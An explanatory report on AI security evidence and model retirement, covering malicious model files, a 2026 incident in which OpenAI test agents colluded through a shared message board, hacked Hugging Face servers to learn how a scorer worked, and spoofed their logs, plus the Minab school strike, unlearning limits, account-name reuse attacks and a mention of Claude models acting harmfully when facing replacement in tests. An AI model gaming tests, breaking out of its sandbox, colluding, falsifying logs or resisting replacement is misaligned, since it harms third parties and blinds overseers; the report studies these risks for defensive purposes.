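Model-sharing sites are one of the few places where researchers know the total number of public files, because a scanner can examine every one. Some model formats can contain program code that runs when someone loads the model, so a criminal can upload a model that takes over the user's computer.

In *Models Are Codes* (2024), Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran a scanner for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face, the best-known of these sites. They checked over 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, and found 91 malicious models (about one in 7,700) and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets.

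Protect AI, a company that sells model security, published a much higher figure in April 2025. It had scanned 1.41 million collections of files on the same site and found "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models had its own collection, 3.7% of the collections had issues, nearly 300 times the researchers' rate. The two scans took place at different times, but the gap probably comes mainly from the wording, since a file that can run code may count as unsafe even if nobody has put harmful code in it.

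For a company choosing a model, the lower figure is the better estimate of deliberate attacks, although the danger is greater than it suggests for obscure models from unknown accounts and smaller for well-known ones. These scans look for harmful code, which is a technical threat, and would not find a backdoor in what the model has learned.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. No outsider directed them. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

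Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI had provided. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

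Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify answers obtained improperly. They hoped material on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, and according to METR this was a stronger motive than stealing answers. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the attack on Hugging Face resulted from a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would mark the test.

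One agent found and shared Hugging Face passwords or similar credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. Other agents then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Agents often recognised that this was outside their task, but joined in to help the others. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon took part.

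OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training, and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory during an evaluation | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
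| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff took it offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed the tests |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice the attack |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert and found the link to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the June alert. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It adds that its incident response leaders did not know in early July how significant the message board was. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked the company whether any OpenAI data were affected. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's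 ignorance of the attack among the main findings.

The threat arose during development, which includes training and testing. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. An assessment that began at deployment, when customers first get access, would have been too late. Testing was also more dangerous than normal use in this case. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

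The agents in this incident were already inside, and OpenAI had given them the credentials they used for their first messages. They had none of the usual motives of criminals or spies, and the main victim was another company. An assessment limited to who might want to break in and how to stop them would not have covered these agents. US agencies now call an event of this kind a control incident.

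OpenAI put the agents in closed environments, so it had considered threats from the agents as well as from outsiders. It seems to have planned for single agents that might try to get out, but not for hundreds that shared discoveries. A better assessment would have covered what an agent does when its task is impossible, which systems two agents can both write to, and who has the authority to stop a run after an alert. Staff could have raised the first two questions at the design stage, before anyone had seen a message board, and by June they had real examples.

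METR's investigation is the best outside evidence, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Their seven agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and they looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July. They could not question the main model. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although METR says the report mentions every important removal. On the forum LessWrong, some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that such an inquiry should not be called independent.

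Investigators will also have trouble reading and trusting the records in future cases. The records were so long that METR relied heavily on AI to read them, mainly a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents had also developed a way to make the log show one command while they ran another. METR found this in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. All the examples it saw were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed better ones. A log that an agent can alter is weak evidence about that agent, so an operator needs a copy that the agent cannot reach.

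California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A smaller case had also come to light through its target. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported that agents run by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs had interacted with its staff and website in late October without its approval. The Incident Database describes attempts to exploit the site and impersonate staff. Both cases suggest that the lack of a report from an operator is poor evidence that its agents have behaved properly.

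### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. It killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports more than 170 deaths, mostly of pupils.

The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website.

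US forces relied on the Maven Smart System to help choose targets during the campaign. Maven is a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources, and it included Anthropic's Claude. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, so most accounts of what went wrong come from unnamed officials and other sources in the press.

In the first accounts of the strike, Reuters (2026) reported on 11 March that outdated targeting data may have led to it, and officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. The officials said the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime.

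Later reports focused on how the intelligence was checked. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to verify the old intelligence again, for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. The Los Angeles Times, as relayed by The Decoder, reported that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that the note was missed and the relevant systems did not share information.

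Officials have also cited over-reliance on AI as an explanation in comments to the press. The companies involved do not accept that their products were to blame. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

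These accounts are largely compatible. An old record could have put the school on a list, a missing note could have kept it there, and a hurried officer could have dismissed the warning. The facts needed to determine the software's role are still not public. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target. An equally important question is what the person who approved the strike could see.

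AI could also have contributed without making any mistake about the school. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If, for illustration, a proper check of one target took two hours, 1,000 targets would need 2,000 hours of work, or 250 people working an eight-hour shift. Faster target selection requires more people to check the results. If a commander doesn't provide them, the people who approve targets have to rely on the list they are given.

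The case could easily end in what Polemi and Praça call loss of accountability, because each explanation makes a different group responsible: the staff who maintain target records, the officials who skipped a check, the commanders who set the pace, or the companies that supplied the software. Saying that a human makes the final decision does not settle who is responsible, because that person may never have seen the analyst's note. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and called for reform and accountability. Just Security examined the legal consequences of strikes based on wrong intelligence.

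Whether or not the AI was at fault, such a system should record when someone last verified each target, who approved it, and each warning and who dismissed it. With those records, investigators could trace the error even if several organisations had contributed to it. The public cannot tell whether such records exist in this case.

The AI Incident Database lists the strike as Incident 1492, with "purportedly" and "reportedly" in the title. If the investigation concludes that the strike would have hit the school in much the same way without AI, the entry will no longer meet the database's test for inclusion.

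### What practitioners report

Surveys can reveal incidents that never became news, because companies may tell researchers in confidence what they would not tell a journalist. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The sample is small and predates the spread of chatbots and agents, but it suggests that few of these organisations could have recognised an attack.

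Grosse and colleagues later asked 139 people who worked with machine learning about attacks they had experienced. Three (2.1%) reported evasion and two (1.4%) reported poisoning. With so few cases, the true share of similar practitioners who have experienced evasion could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%, even if everyone surveyed had noticed every attack.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners about how they used AI. They found that the attacks researchers study were relevant to real systems, but that the research often assumed attackers had information they would seldom have in practice. This somewhat supports the view that such attacks are rare.

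IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* is among the most useful of the more recent surveys, although IBM sells security services. It covered 600 organisations, of which 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application and another 8% did not know whether they had suffered one. The 13% does not contradict the earlier survey, because every organisation in IBM's sample had suffered a data breach of some kind, and breaking into an AI application with a stolen password counts as an AI breach even though it involves no poisoning or evasion. Of the organisations that reported an AI breach, 97% lacked proper controls on access to their AI systems.

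The ten national authorities in ENISA's 2023 survey probably had no comparable figures on attacks on AI systems, since none reported requiring AI-specific metrics.

### Rare attacks or unnoticed ones

The low counts may mean that attacks on AI are rare, perhaps because criminals can usually get what they want with a stolen password or a fake invoice. Or attacks may be common, but organisations fail to notice them.

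The share of organisations that report an attack is roughly the share attacked multiplied by the chance that a victim notices the attack and is willing to report it. If 2.1% report an attack, the true figure is 2.1% if every victim notices and reports, but 21% if only one in ten does. Researchers cannot tell from the survey alone which figure is right.

Some threats are easier for an organisation to notice than others. An operator should usually notice within minutes if an agent deletes its database, though it may not disclose the incident. Poisoned records can look like ordinary mistakes for years. OpenAI had monitoring tools and a security team, but it still learned of the Hugging Face attack a week after it had ended. A welfare office with two data scientists is unlikely to do better against a threat that is harder to detect.

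Low counts are therefore reasonable evidence that easily noticed attacks on AI are uncommon, but weak evidence that poisoning, backdoors and unequal errors are. For these, an assessor should treat the recorded figure as a minimum and hardly change the upper end of the estimate.

An organisation can measure how likely it is to notice tampering. The welfare office could ask an auditor to alter 20 old investigation results in a copy of its training records, without telling the staff who check them. If the staff find only three, they would probably miss most real tampering of the same kind, so a year with no discovered cases would be weak evidence that none had occurred. If they find 19, a year with no discovered cases would be good evidence for moving the estimate towards 0.001.

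## Case reports on retiring AI systems

The welfare office in the earlier example can test its staff with altered records only while it still has the records. When it retires its model, it has to decide what to delete, with little research to guide it, because researchers seldom study a system after its owner switches it off. The evidence comes mainly from regulators' orders, press reports, one security demonstration and companies' own announcements. These sources show what can go wrong at this stage but not how often.

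*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) distinguishes systems that their owners chose to abandon from those that a law or policy ended. Amsterdam chose to shelve Smart Check, whereas a US regulator banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance.

### What remains after the switch-off

Switching off a model stops new scores but leaves almost everything else in place. These are illustrations for the welfare office:

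| What remains | What can go wrong | What the office could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and logs | An intruder copies files that nobody watches any more | Delete what it no longer needs, including backups |
| Copies of the model | A contractor keeps using one | Record every copy from the start |
| Credentials | The model's old password still opens the claims database | Cancel them on the day of the shutdown |
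| Connected services | Payment software treats a missing score as zero | Run for a week without the model first |
| Past decisions | A claimant appeals and nobody can reproduce her score | Keep the inputs and model version until the appeal period ends |
| People who relied on it | Investigators no longer know how to choose cases themselves | Retrain them before the shutdown |

Majumdar and colleagues warn that work can depend on a system in ways that are not obvious, and that staff may carry old assumptions to its successor. A case in *The Fall of an Algorithm* shows how that could happen. Several hundred US hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After outside investigators found flaws, Epic released a second version with completely different inputs and a different target, and recommended training it on each hospital's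 own data. A nurse who had learned when to distrust the old alerts would have had to learn this again for the new ones.

### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sometimes requires companies to destroy models as well as data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, because the company gives up what it gained by breaking the law. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, over data illegally collected from Facebook users. Three later settlements extended it:

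| Year | Company | Source of the data | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Everalbum, maker of a photo app | Users' photos | Photos from closed accounts, facial data created without consent, and models developed with users' biometric information |
| 2022 | WW, formerly Weight Watchers | Children using its Kurbo app | Data collected without proper parental consent, and any models developed with it |
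| 2023 | Rite Aid | Shop cameras, employees' phones and news stories | Images collected for facial recognition, and any algorithms developed with them |

The FTC's summary of its work from June 2021 to January 2025 also lists Avast, Amazon's Alexa, Ring and Edmodo among the cases where the agency required companies to delete models or algorithms. The list is incomplete because it omits Rite Aid, even though the FTC's announcement of that settlement mentions algorithms.

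Regulators can order deletion more easily than they can check it. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy the models and confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The agency could demand records and interview staff, but the deletion terms did not require an outside expert to inspect the company's servers, so the main evidence was the company's own statement. Rite Aid's chief executive must certify compliance every year. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence they need to stop an AI system. A similar right would help them check deletions.

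A sworn statement discourages lying, but an honest executive may not know about a copy on an engineer's laptop. An inspector can confirm that a file is no longer on a particular server, but cannot rule out copies elsewhere. If the company has kept a list of copies since training, the inspector at least knows where to look.

A more recent case shows the difference between deleting data and deleting models. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave 3 million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026 and did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the agency in April that it had deleted the data, and separately told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. Clarifai did not answer questions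 about how many models there were or how long they had been in use.

Such orders may become rarer. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said deletion remedies were "viewed as the more extreme measures" but that all options remained open, Law360 reported. *Position* (2026), a paper on infringement during training, argues that remedies should extend to the model itself, because a company that has to delete only the source files keeps the abilities it gained from them, and breaking the rules may cost less than buying a licence.

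That argument is strongest for a model built mainly on improperly obtained data. Destroying a model over a small part of its data would hurt customers who did nothing wrong. An order may also come too late to reach every copy. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that nobody knew how the FTC would treat a company that had openly released a model covered by such an order.

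Copies can spread even when a platform acts on its own initiative. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted at least 50,000 models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. 404 Media found that users were uploading copies to Hugging Face under generic names such as "Test model". Civitai had a cryptographic hash for each file, which another site could use to recognise exact copies, but even a slight change to a file would change its hash.

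### Removing one person's data

Removing only one person's record from a model is harder than deleting the whole model. With a simple average, the owner can remove a record exactly. For example, the average of four rents of €500, €600, €700 and €1,000 is €700. If the fourth tenant asks the office to delete her rent, it can calculate the new average as (4 × 700 − 1,000)/3 = €600. The owner of a neural network can't subtract a record this way, because each record slightly changes the parameters, and those changes affect what the model learns from every later record.

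*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that the surest way to remove a record is to delete it from the training data and train a new model. This is often too expensive for a large model, especially if thousands of people make requests at different times. California gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, or 90 with an extension. Some methods reduce the amount of retraining, but developers have to prepare for them before training the original model.

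Many methods presented as "unlearning" suppress information rather than remove it, by adjusting the model or filtering its answers. Bogen and colleagues stress that removal and suppression are different goals, and that neither guarantees the other. A filter that blocks a woman's phone number may need to store the number to recognise it. A model retrained without her medical record might still guess her illness from what it learned about similar people and the details in a user's question.

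They illustrate the second problem with CommonCanvas, an image model whose developers trained it only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something resembling Mickey Mouse, because the training data include people's holiday photos from places such as Disney World. Removing every picture with a mouse in it would prevent this but damage much else.

Suppression can also fail after an ordinary technical change. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing each parameter less precisely. Models treated with unlearning methods that try to protect their other abilities retained, on average, 21% of the knowledge that should have been removed. After quantization to four bits per parameter, they retained 83%.

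This is probably because these methods change the parameters only slightly, to avoid damaging anything else. If a method moves a parameter from 0.52 to 0.51, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.5, and the change disappears. The researchers mostly tried to remove collections of texts such as books and news articles, so the percentages may not apply to one person's record. But a supplier who tests the full model and then ships a compressed one could honestly report a deletion that no longer works in the shipped model.

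If a supplier promises to "unlearn" a claimant's data, the welfare office should ask whether the supplier will retrain the model, adjust it or filter its answers. The office should also repeat any test on the version it will use. Its own fraud model is small, so retraining it without the claimant's record is probably affordable and much easier to defend.

### Names that someone else can take

Deleting a model can create a vulnerability. On Hugging Face, developers refer to a model by its owner's account name and the model's name. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that when an owner deleted an account, someone else could register the old name and publish a different model under it. Software that still fetched the original model by name could then load the replacement.

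SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that the researchers used this method to gain access to computing environments on both companies' AI platforms. They also found thousands of open-source projects that could be exposed. The demonstration shows that the weakness was real and widespread, but not that criminals were using it.

The researchers notified Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Google began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared, but Unit 42 warned that any organisation fetching models by name alone remained at risk. Unit 42 recommended specifying the exact version of a model to fetch or keeping a copy in a trusted place.

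The threat of a stranger taking a closed account's name is easy to leave out of a retirement plan, because the original owner suffers no loss and may have done nothing wrong. The owner could prevent it by keeping the empty account open. The sharing site could do more by never reissuing old names, since it can protect everyone at once and many owners will not know about the problem.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

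People can also depend on a model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o's style, and others described losing a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates demand, because most free users could no longer choose it. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

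The protests show that some people cared a great deal, but not how many suffered lasting harm. People who write angry or grieving posts are not a random sample, and the trials of companion chatbots ended too early to measure this kind of loss. Users had notice of the second withdrawal but not the first. No one seems to have measured their distress in a comparable way after each, so how much the notice helped is unknown.

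A company can also lose a model that its supplier had no plan to retire. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July. An organisation that relies on an outside model therefore needs a way to work without it from the day it starts using it, even if the supplier has announced no retirement date.

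### Reasons to keep a retired model

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (parameters) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers future releases and models that Anthropic uses extensively in-house. Preserving a model does not mean keeping it available to users, which costs far more than storing the files.

Anthropic gave several reasons for promising to preserve retired models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object, so the company hoped that preservation would make such behaviour less likely. It also thought that models might have morally relevant preferences, though it was uncertain. The announcement included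 no measurement of whether the promise changes how a model behaves.

The usual security advice is to delete retired models, because nobody can steal a deleted model and a stored one may still reveal its training data. Majumdar and colleagues describe old data and logs as both a continuing privacy risk and a valuable record of how a system failed.

In most cases, the decision to keep or delete a retired model should depend on its training data. A model trained on welfare claims contains information about people who had little choice about supplying it, so the office needs a strong reason to keep the model. An appeal is one such reason, because a claimant who contests an old investigation may need someone to run her claim through the same version of the model. The office could keep that version offline, with access for two named people, and delete it when the last appeal period ends.

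The Everalbum order handled a similar conflict sensibly. The company could keep material it needed as evidence in a lawsuit, but had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and which legal duty required it. Once the duty ended, the company had 30 days to confirm that it had deleted the material. Anthropic's promise has no comparable end date, and it does not settle who would hold the weights if the company closed. An owner can be in bankruptcy while it still has data and models to dispose of, as Rite Aid was when it agreed to its order.

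### What the European standard leaves out

ETSI's two provisions on secure disposal in EN 304 223 would have helped with leftover records like Everalbum's photos, but they cover little else in these cases. The decommissioning provision lists "applicable data and configuration details" but does not mention the model, although the heading above it refers to proper disposal of both data and models. An operator could follow the wording and still leave the model on a server.

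Neither provision covers copies that other organisations hold, whereas Rite Aid also had to direct third parties to delete images and algorithms. The provisions also don't mention account names on sharing sites. Another part of the standard offers some protection by requiring developers to publish hashes of the model components they supply. A customer who checks the hash would notice if a stranger had uploaded a file under an old account name.

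ETSI requires operators to tell users before updating a model, but has no matching rule for withdrawing one. OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 might count as an update, whereas closing a companion chatbot would not. ETSI's disposal provisions also set no period for keeping the records behind old decisions. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments and found that none fully specifies what an organisation must preserve when it shuts down a system.

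ETSI wrote a baseline security standard, so it could reasonably leave appeals and emotional dependence to others. Short provisions also suit very different systems. But an operator could meet both provisions without checking that anything had been deleted or disabled. A month after the shutdown, the welfare office's records manager could try the old passwords, search the servers and backups for the model's hash, and ask each contractor to confirm in writing that it has deleted its copies.
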